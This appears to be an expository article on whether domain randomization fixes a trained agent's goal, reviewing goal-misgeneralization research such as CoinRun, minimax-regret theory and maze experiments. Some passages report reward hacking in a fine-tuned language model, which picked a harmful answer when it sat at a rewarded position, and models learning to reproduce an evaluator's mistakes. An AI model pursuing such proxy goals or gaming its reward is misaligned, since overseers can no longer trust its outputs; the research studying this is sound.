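# Whether Randomizing Training Contexts Gives Fine-Tuned Models Robust Goals or New Shortcuts

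## Contexts, goals and shortcuts

Domain randomization means training a machine-learning system on the same task under varied circumstances. A simulated robot might be trained on one movement under many settings of friction, weight and lighting, or a language model on one kind of question under many different instructions. The usual aim is robustness, since a system that performs well in a wide range of circumstances is more likely to perform well in new ones. Some designers also hope that, if the circumstances vary enough, only the goal they intended will earn reward in all of them, and the system will keep pursuing that goal wherever it is used.

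The circumstances make up the *context*, which is everything about a training situation other than the goal, such as the wording of a prompt, the tools a model can use, the layout of a room, the physics of a simulator, or the position of a camera. Whether varying the context can fix the goal depends a good deal on which parts of it vary. How the training works helps explain why.

### Learning from reward and from examples

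In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward according to rules set by the designer. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward per attempt, or episode. The policy usually starts as a neural network with random settings, so the agent's first actions are nearly random.

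Language models acquire most of their abilities when developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning is the further training that follows, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts $x$ with good responses $y$ and adjusts the model $\pi$ to minimize the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which makes the example responses more probable. The model learns to imitate whatever patterns the examples contain, including accidental ones. In RL fine-tuning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function $r(x,y)$ scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This strengthens whatever the model already does that scores well, regardless of why it scores well.

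The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists some ways in which fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning differs from training an agent on a game. The whole response usually counts as one action and gets one score, and developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The book also explains the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. The system prompt is one of the easiest parts of a language model's context to vary.

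### Domain randomization as a procedure

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats a context as the seed, label or list of parameters that specifies one version of the task. The context changes only between episodes. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) go through the decisions a designer has to make when randomizing contexts for robots.

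The designer chooses the axes, meaning which features will vary. Some choices accomplish nothing: the mass of an idealized rolling ball has no effect on how it rolls. Others, like the length of a pendulum that the robot has to balance, matter a great deal. Then come the ranges. Noise that is too weak makes the exercise pointless, and noise that is too strong stops the agent from learning at all. After that the computer draws a fresh context from the chosen distribution, usually once per episode, and training proceeds on whatever comes up. (Roboticists were adding random noise to simulated sensors and motors in the 1990s, well before deep learning.) In symbols, training looks for the policy settings $\theta$ that maximize

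$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right],$$

where $\xi$ is a context, $p(\xi)$ is the designer's distribution and $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the reward that the policy can expect in that context.

The formula is an average, so a context that comes up once in a thousand episodes contributes about a thousandth of the total, and one that never comes up contributes nothing. The contexts that can come up form the *support* of the distribution, and the designer determines it by choosing the axes and the ranges.

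### A coin at the right-hand end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a small platform game. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin at the far right is the only source of reward. Fixed and moving obstacles lie in between, and an attempt ends if the agent hits one or runs out of time. A generator builds each level from a random seed, picking a difficulty and then the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. Agents given an unlimited supply of levels encountered about two million different ones.

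All this variety was meant to catch memorization. An agent trained on a few hundred levels can largely memorize them and then do badly on a new one. Training on more levels fixes this. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

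In all two million levels of CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end. One policy might find the coin and go to it, while another runs right, avoids obstacles and would behave the same if there were no coin. Both get the same reward in every level the generator can produce, so $J$ is equal for the two policies however the levels are weighted, and adding ten million levels from the same generator would not change this. The reward is also correct, since the designer wanted the agent to get the coin and rewards only that.

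In this example, "get the coin" is the *intended goal* and "go right" is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training but not elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level never discourages fully pursuing the proxy goal.

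Now put the coin halfway along, on a ledge that the agent can run past. The policy that looks for the coin still gets paid and the policy that runs right usually does not. This is a *distinguishing situation*, one where pursuing the proxy earns clearly less than pursuing the intended goal. The shortfall has a name as well. The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in a context $\xi$ is

$$\max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \xi) - V(\pi, \xi),$$

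the best expected reward that any policy could achieve there minus what this policy achieves, with $V$ measured by the intended goal. Running right has no regret in the original levels and a lot of it when the coin is on the ledge.

"Diverse training" can mean varying the background or varying the cue that competes with the goal. Cobbe, Klimov and their colleagues varied the background by covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles, a trick they compare to domain randomization in robotics. This helped their agents on new levels, but it left the coin where it was, and moving the coin is what varies the competing cue. They also built a harder variant of the game with several coins scattered at random over the platforms, where running right would be a poor strategy. They wanted to test exploration and memory, but the design also broke the link between coins and the right-hand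 side. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) turned CoinRun into a test of goals in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They conclude that varied levels are not enough and that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

The same thing happens outside games, even in models that are not agents. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with this arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. A *shortcut* is reliance on a feature that predicts the right behaviour in training but isn't the reason for it, as when an image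 classifier recognizes cows by the grass they stand on. The goal "go right" is also a shortcut in this sense.

### Failing to act, and acting for the wrong goal

An agent may miss the coin in a new level because it plays new levels badly, for example by getting stuck behind a wall or walking into an obstacle. This is a capability failure. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent keeps its skill but pursues the proxy goal, so it crosses the level without trouble and runs past the coin.

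*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that lost its abilities in one new setting and, in another, kept them but pursued the wrong goal. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected so much negative reward that it would have done better by standing still. Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralization only if the system behaves badly in the new setting, visibly keeps its abilities, could have achieved the intended goal there, and does nearly as well as possible at some other task that an observer can name. A "goal" in this sense is a description that fits the system's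 behaviour, and using the term doesn't assume that the system represents a goal internally or wants anything.

Language models make the distinction easier to see because they write out their working. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a language-model equivalent of the coin at the right-hand end. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option questions, always placed the correct answer at option A, and used RL fine-tuning to reward correct choices. When they then shuffled the options, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose A on about 99% of the test questions and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would give. The same model got about 67% right after training with shuffled options.

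The model could often still do the arithmetic. On 29% of the questions, a mechanical check found the right number in the model's working but a wrong final choice. Using a second language model as judge gave a figure of 43%. The two measures differ enough that the true rate is uncertain, but the mechanical check found almost no such cases after shuffled training. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems under the same biased reward. Because the reward fitted both goals equally well, the difference in which goal they learned must have come from the models themselves. Langosco and colleagues expect models to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy uses simpler features or brings reward more often along the way.

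### What randomization can produce

Suppose the designer of the coin game now randomizes more of it. The agent might then learn the intended goal of getting the coin, and go to it even in levels unlike any it has seen.

Another possibility is that the old proxy survives. This can always happen if the randomization varies only things like wall colours and obstacle speeds, since running to the right still earns the full reward. It can also happen if the coin moves only very rarely, because a rare loss barely changes the average.

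The remaining possibility is a *conditional policy*, a learned rule that behaves one way when some cue is present and another way when it is absent. Suppose the generator moves the coin only in levels with a night sky. An agent that looks for the coin at night and runs right by day will earn full reward in every training level, but it will run past a coin placed on a ledge in a daytime level. The agent has used the variety the designer added to tell the two kinds of level apart. A good agent also responds to its surroundings, for example by jumping over obstacles, but a conditional policy becomes a problem when the cue changes the agent's goal.

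Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a way to think about how this could come about in a language model. They treat the model as a weighted mixture of policies,

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x),$$

and argue that RL fine-tuning may mostly shift the weights $w_i$ towards whichever policies score best on the training distribution, leaving the policies themselves as they were. What a winning policy does outside the support plays no part in its winning. To demonstrate this they used supervised fine-tuning to give a small model two policies. One answers questions that carry the label A and refuses questions that carry the label B, and the other does the reverse. Rewarding correct answers under label A then produced a model that refused the very same questions under label B. They planted these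 policies deliberately, so the experiment establishes that the mechanism is possible and leaves open how often ordinary training leads to it.

### The held-out test

The standard way to check a trained model is to test it on fresh samples from the training distribution. In CoinRun, these are levels generated from new seeds, and the best agents of Cobbe, Klimov and their colleagues solved about 98% of them. An agent that only runs right could score just as well, because the generator also puts the coin at the right-hand end of the test levels. Fresh samples reveal memorization, but they cannot distinguish the intended goal from a proxy that matches it everywhere in the training distribution, because they carry the same correlation as the training data. A conditional policy passes this test for the same reason.

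A test situation held out from training can separate two correlated goals if the correlation no longer holds there and the goals call for visibly different behaviour. The test then shows which goal the behaviour follows. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, then place each agent in new mazes with two objects and record which it reaches first. For example, an agent that has learned to reach red crosses might meet a red ring and a blue cross. They also record the attempts in which the agent reaches neither object, so that incompetence is not mistaken for a preference.

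An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues calculate how often that would happen by chance. Swapping the cues also helps. Mishra and colleagues gave their biased Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful option and an honest one. It picked the harmful option on 84% of samples when that option was in position A, and on 0% when the same text was in position B. The comparison used a single prompt, but it shows that on this prompt the model was following position, whatever the text said.

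A test of this kind can only distinguish between goals that the tester thought to set against each other. An agent that runs past a moved coin may be following "go right" or "go to the wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues needed a further test, with an end wall that the agent could pass through, to tell which. Conditional policies are even harder to identify because the tester has to guess the cue. In the night sky example, the agent would behave perfectly if the coin were moved at night. Only moving the coin in daylight, a combination that never occurred in training, would reveal the other rule.

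## What theory says a training distribution can guarantee

A designer who knows about the coin problem can move the coin in some of the training levels. The number of levels that must change depends on how close training gets to a perfect score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out this dependence for training that maximizes the average score across levels, and prove that, under some assumptions, a different training objective removes it.

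### Rare levels in an average

Their model scales reward so that the total for one attempt lies between 0 and 1. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended reward by more than $C$. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and all the rest are non-distinguishing, as defined earlier. The dangerous case is $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1.

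Real training does not reach the maximum reward, so a policy counts as acceptable in the model if its average reward in training is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of that maximum. The theorem is that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but earns an intended reward more than $\beta C$ below the highest achievable there.

The proof constructs the policy. In every distinguishing level it follows a proxy-optimal policy that loses more than $C$, and in every other level it follows any proxy-optimal policy, which by definition loses nothing. Its training losses all come from the distinguishing levels, where it can lose at most 1, so

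$$\text{training shortfall} \le \alpha \cdot 1 \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{deployment shortfall} > \beta \cdot C.$$

Suppose the coin is worth 1 and lies off the usual path in 1% of training levels ($\alpha = 0.01$). Training can end anywhere within 0.02 of the best average reward ($\varepsilon = 0.02$). In deployment the coin is always off the path ($\beta = 1$), and an agent that ignores it and runs to the right loses more than 0.8 ($C = 0.8$). In training the same agent loses at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. An agent that always heads for the coin but falls into a pit in 2% of levels loses 0.02 in training, so it scores lower there than the agent with the wrong goal.

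Raising $\alpha$ to 5% rules out an agent that always runs right, since it would now lose more than $0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$, but it doesn't rule out every conditional policy. Suppose two-fifths of the levels with a moved coin have a daytime sky, which makes them 2% of all training levels. An agent that goes to the coin at night and runs right by day loses at most 0.02, so it is acceptable, yet it loses more than 0.8 if people then use it only in daytime levels with a moved coin. In general, an acceptable policy can pursue the proxy in any set of levels that makes up no more than $\varepsilon$ of training. A designer who checks only the total share of distinguishing levels can therefore miss that one kind of them is too rare.

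The theorem shows that an acceptable policy can pursue the proxy, but many policies that go to the coin are acceptable too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out anything that would make training favour one acceptable policy over another, such as which goal is easier for a network to learn. How often training ends up with the proxy has to be measured in experiments, such as the grid-world tests they ran alongside the proofs. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is also hard to determine from a training run, because a designer rarely knows the best achievable average.

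With $\varepsilon = 0$, any positive share of moved coins would be enough, since a policy that lost anything in a level with positive probability would miss the maximum. But perfect optimization does not help when $\alpha$ is zero, as in the original CoinRun. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that are exactly optimal in training. The paper calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the goals diverge badly in a new situation, and the training method might return any agent that is optimal in training, then it might return one that competently pursues the wrong goal in that situation.

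### Minimax regret

Instead of averaging over a fixed distribution, a designer can train against an adversary, a program that looks for the levels where the current policy has the most regret. The objective is to find a policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi; \Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any distribution over the available levels and $G$ is the policy's average regret under it. This is the minimax regret objective. An agent that ignores the coin scores badly on it even if the original generator moves the coin once in a million levels, because the adversary can concentrate on those levels.

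Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value of this objective, its regret in deployment is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the mix of levels there. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because in this model the policy can see which level it is in and could play each one perfectly. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$, and its regret in deployment can't be higher, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution. In the numerical example, the guarantee limits the deployment loss to 0.02, while training on the average allowed a loss of more than 0.8.

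The adversary has to maximize regret rather than minimize reward. If walls enclose the coin in some level, every policy earns nothing there. An adversary that minimized reward could choose that level forever, and the agent would learn nothing about which goal to pursue. Regret in that level is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret chooses other levels. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only gradually. If it always gets within $\eta$ of the highest regret, the limit becomes $\varepsilon + \eta$.

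Conversely, any policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every possible distribution of levels must be an approximate minimax regret policy, however the designer arrived at it.

The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything about its level. If the coin is behind one of two closed doors and the agent gets one try, its regret will be at least 0.5 for one of the two positions, whatever it does. Once its worst case is 0.5, reducing a regret of 0.4 in some other level doesn't improve the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term to the limit to account for this. For a deployment without such doors, where zero regret is possible, the limit in this example would be $0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52$, which is loose enough to allow a proxy goal.

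Two assumptions matter even more. The first is that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels, though the designer doesn't need to know what the proxy goal is. If the level space contains no moved coins, the theorem covers only deployments that contain none either. The second is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. That is easy enough with a coin, but Friedl and colleagues describe a serious problem when a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every training label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward. The two goals diverge on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

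An adversary can't fix this by adding the subtle bugs to training, because the engineer would label them wrongly and training would reward the wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the resulting reward in all situations reproduces the evaluator's judgement. Minimax regret would enforce the wrong goal more thoroughly here, since it measures regret against the evaluator's labels.

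### Working out which environment it is

Robot designers mostly use randomization for a different problem, in which the goal is clear but nobody knows the exact friction of the floor or the weight of the arm. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a policy trained on many simulators can lose on the real robot. The paper models the simulator as a set of $M$ possible environments, with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics, and assumes that the real environment is in the set. Each training episode takes place in one of these environments, and the agent doesn't know which. The sim-to-real gap of a policy is its regret in the real environment.

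Nobody knows exactly what the policy with the best average does, so Chen and colleagues compare it with one they can describe. This comparison policy goes to places where the candidate environments respond differently, tries actions there, and discards the candidates that don't fit the results. It then acts optimally for the environment that remains. Suppose it loses at most $c$ in every environment. The policy with the best average then has an average loss of at most $c$, so its losses over all $M$ environments total at most $Mc$. No loss is negative, so its loss in the real environment is also at most $Mc$.

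This argument has the familiar weakness of an average. If the real environment has probability $p$ in training, the bound is $c/p$, so an environment that rarely comes up gets a weak guarantee. (For the same reason, as *SPiDR* (2025) points out, a safety limit that holds on average over the simulators may not hold on the real robot.)

If every two environments differ clearly somewhere, the gap grows only with powers of the logarithm of the episode length $H$. Without this condition, Chen and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of the order of

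$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)},$$

where $D$ limits how many steps the agent needs, on average, to get from any state to any other. The important part is $\sqrt{H}$. An agent that keeps making the same mistake loses an amount proportional to $H$, so if an episode becomes a hundred times longer, its loss grows a hundredfold. Here the bound grows only about tenfold, and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues also show that no policy can avoid a gap of order $\sqrt{H}$ in the hardest cases.

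The policy needs memory for this to work. Suppose a walking robot has to take short steps on a slippery floor and long ones on carpet, but can't see which floor it is on. Without memory, it has to settle on a compromise that makes every step worse than it could be. With memory, it can learn a procedure for finding out which floor it is on. It takes a step, detects any slip and adjusts, and after that it loses very little performance.

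The bound also requires mistakes to be reversible, which the limit $D$ ensures. If the robot can fall down a staircase while testing the floor, the gap can be proportional to $H$ again. When the possible environments form a continuous range, training must have a reasonable chance of drawing one close to reality, and the policy must perform similarly in similar environments. The analysis also assumes that training finds the policy with the best average performance, and that the set of actions is finite, whereas most robots can vary their motor commands continuously. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that all the bounds known to its authors share this restriction to finite actions.

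Widening the ranges makes the set more likely to include the real environment, but it also increases $M$, which loosens the proven limit. The theorem does not cover a real environment outside the set, whether the difference is a coin on a ledge or a floor more slippery than any in the simulator.

Memory lets a policy adapt to its environment, but also gives it more ways to become conditional in the harmful sense. A policy that infers from a slip what kind of floor it is on and changes its gait has the same structure as one that infers from an early sign that the coin moves in this kind of episode. Training rewards both inferences if they predict reward. Even without memory, a policy can react to a cue that is always visible, such as the colour of the sky, but memory lets it also use cues that appear once or emerge over several steps. The bound doesn't distinguish useful cues from accidental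 ones, because both help within the training set.

### The training distribution as a prior

In Bayesian terms, the distribution that the designer chose is a prior, a statement of how likely each environment is before the agent has observed anything. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, describe domain randomization in this way and call the policy with the best average the optimal Bayes policy. After a history $h$ of observations and actions, such a policy acts as if it had updated the prior by Bayes' rule,

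$$p(\xi \mid h) \propto p(\xi)\, p(h \mid \xi),$$

and then chosen whatever gives the highest expected reward over the rest of the episode, counting the value of finding out more.

Trained networks can come very close to Bayes-optimal behaviour. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained networks with memory on 14 simple tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution. The network predicted the next item in a random sequence in ten of the tasks and chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts in the other four. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the hidden probabilities changed between episodes. By the end of training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that of the Bayes-optimal agents.

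The networks' internal workings also largely matched those of a Bayesian agent. Mikulik and colleagues could translate the networks' internal states into the statistics the agent needs, such as the number of wins and losses on each machine. Translating the agent's statistics into network states was less accurate, probably because the networks also kept unnecessary details like the order of the outcomes. The result applies when the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. Mikulik and colleagues leave open what happens in more complex tasks, where either condition can fail.

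To the extent that the description fits, the agent adopts the designer's assumptions. Suppose a slot machine's chance of paying out is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After three wins in three tries, the correct estimate of that chance is $4/5$. If the designer trained the agent only on chances between 0.4 and 0.6, its estimate can never go above 0.6, even after a thousand wins in a row. In the formula, an environment with $p(\xi) = 0$ keeps a probability of zero whatever the agent observes.

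If an agent in the coin game sees only the part of the level around it, and the coin is at the right-hand end in 99% of training levels, running right at the start is the correct decision under this prior. An agent that does so may still have learned the intended goal. If the generator moves the coin only at night, the best policy under the prior depends on the time of day. If the agent then sees a coin on a ledge in daylight, Bayes' rule gives no answer because the prior gave that observation zero probability, and training never rewarded or penalized any action in that situation.

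Bayes-optimal agents have no special response to unfamiliar situations. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes them as acting as if the uncertainty were known, and proposes changes to training that make agents behave differently when they lack knowledge.

The designer can also estimate the prior from data. Fickinger and colleagues analyse methods that fit the distribution of simulator settings to recordings from the real robot before training begins. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the true settings as recordings accumulate, provided the simulator can reproduce the real dynamics and the data are enough to tell the settings apart. The designer can then base friction and mass on measurements instead of guesses. The designer must still choose the reward, because the recordings contain only states, actions and the states that followed.

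### What a robust agent has to know

Perhaps an agent that copes with enough different changes has to understand how its world works rather than rely on shortcuts. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of this. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how. The changes they consider are local interventions, which alter one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting an object's position, as in moving the coin.

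Their theorem concerns an agent that makes the best decision under every local intervention and every random mixture of them. An observer can use this agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the reward, including variables the agent never observes directly. If the agent has a small regret, the observer can recover only an approximate model, which may miss some weak causal links and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

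The proof uses the points where the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose action 1 beats action 2 by 0.3 under one intervention and loses to it by 0.1 under another. If the first intervention happens with probability $q$ and the second otherwise, the actions are equally good when $0.3q - 0.1(1-q) = 0$, which gives $q = 0.25$. An observer who sees the agent switch at 0.25 learns that action 1's advantage under the first intervention is three times its disadvantage under the second. Enough of these switching points determine the whole model.

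This takes a great deal of robustness. The agent has to handle interventions on every variable in the environment, though the theorem allows it to know which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on the environment, and a few finely balanced cases are exceptions. The theorem also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, such as classifying an image, which leaves out CoinRun and most robots. (Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to agents that do affect their environment in 2025, in a paper that Friedl and colleagues cite.)

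The result shows that robustness implies causal knowledge, but not that varied training produces either. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. If two variables always change together, the data may fit several causal explanations, and telling them apart requires data in which one variable changes on its own.

Even a perfect causal model does not determine which goal an agent pursues. Richens and Everitt hold the reward function fixed, and they also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any reward defined on its variables. An agent that knows where the coin and obstacles are and how far it can jump can use that knowledge to reach either the coin or the right-hand wall. Friedl and colleagues make the same point about the theorem.

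Some guarantees extend to environments not seen in training, but they require an assumption about what stays the same. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues, 2023) studies decisions such as whether to treat a patient, using data from several environments. In one example, the typical outcome differs between environments, but for a patient with measurement $x$ the treatment always adds $1 + x$ to it. Treating everyone with $x$ above $-1$ is then right in any environment where this effect holds, including new ones. If the environments vary enough, a policy based on such an unchanging effect also has the best worst-case performance. A statistical test can check whether the effect is the same across the observed environments, but the designer has to assume that it holds in a new one.

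## Experiments with game-playing agents

The theorem about average reward describes when training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy, but not how often this happens. Simple games are well suited to measuring the frequency, because an experimenter can train many agents with the same network, reward and algorithm, and change only the share of levels in which the proxy fails. Any change in behaviour must then come from that share. Repeating the experiment with different shares shows roughly how many of these levels are needed to prevent agents from pursuing the proxy.

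Agents need some variety in training before the question of goals arises. In an experiment with their 16 games, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests with levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. Such agents can't misgeneralize a goal, because that requires keeping their skill in new levels.

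### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, varying how many of the levels had a randomly placed coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end generally ran past a moved coin and finished the level without it. Agents did this much less often when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and even less often when the share was larger.

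Even agents that had never seen the coin moved missed it slightly less often than if they had ignored it. Langosco and colleagues found this by making the coin invisible and counting how often the agents picked it up by accident. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

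Shah and colleagues also varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be placed. Agents trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere. Although the coin was never far from the end in training, it was short of the end in about two-thirds of the levels, because it was equally likely to be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along.

A similar change worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to the corner even when they put the cheese elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and increased the region's size from 1 to 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze as the region grew, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner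 is still a good start when the cheese is only a few squares from it.

The training algorithm in these experiments has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different proxies. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, and in a sample of 950 images it did not discernibly change when a coin was present. A designer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been wrong.

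### Colours, keys and monsters

In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, so the agent couldn't use location as a proxy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. If the designer meant "reach the line", the agent had learned the wrong goal, but nothing in training favoured shape over colour.

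Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and found a more accidental explanation for why such agents seem to prefer colour to shape. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. In a simpler maze without this difference, most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

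The agent receives the red, green and blue parts of the image as separate grids of numbers, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using only the red grid, which makes green lines hard to detect, or only the green grid, which makes red lines hard to detect. The random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels, can affect which grid it uses. This explains only part of the behaviour, since in a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

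Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, with different random seeds but otherwise identical training. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still playing well. Testing one trained agent is therefore limited evidence of how another agent trained the same way will behave.

In the keys and chests game of Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, earning a reward for each chest. The training mazes varied, but always had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

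Shah and colleagues varied only the length of the training episodes, which lasted 25, 100 or 200 steps, and tested all the agents on 200 steps. The agents moved around a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. They gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point when a monster attacked, unless they had a shield, in which case the shield and the monster both disappeared. The best plan is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

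The agents from 25-step training had almost always had monsters around them. In the longer test they destroyed the monsters, then kept collecting shields when they could have collected apples. The agents from 100-step training behaved almost exactly like those from 200-step training. All of the agents had earned points for apples and never for shields, so the short episodes contained enough information to tell the goals apart. But collecting too many shields barely lowered the score in 25 steps. The agents also created the new situation themselves by succeeding in destroying the monsters.

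Agents can also add variety to their own training by exploring. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this using a cross-shaped world with the goal in the centre. In each of four training levels, the agent starts at the end of a different arm, against a different background colour. If it always goes straight to the goal, each colour is paired with a single correct move, and the agent can learn to act on colour alone. If it first wanders to the other arms, it encounters every correct move against every colour, which removes the correlation between colour and move.

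One method begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration, which improved performance on unfamiliar levels in several benchmarks. The agent must also learn accurate values for the extra situations it encounters, because inaccurate ones can introduce new accidental correlations. Exploration would not have helped in the original CoinRun, where the coin stays at the right-hand end of the level however much the agent explores.

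### How many levels have to differ

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with much smaller shares of distinguishing levels than Langosco and colleagues did. They built three maze games on a 13-by-13 grid and varied the share $\alpha$ from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Plain domain randomization needed the following shares to work.

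| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

At lower shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they went to the corner, reached the dish or collected too many keys, so they had kept their skills but were pursuing the proxy.

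The dish game shows that the required share can depend heavily on a design detail. The agent observes the maze as a stack of grids, each marking one kind of object. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish on six grids and the cheese on only one, to make the dish the easier goal to learn. When they marked the dish on one grid, plain randomization was fairly reliable even at very small shares, but it became much less reliable as they added more grids for the dish.

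Training length also matters. In the dish game, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped pursuing the proxy when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not solve the problem. The theory would suggest some improvement, because longer training should bring the agent closer to the best possible average, which reduces the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in the theorem.

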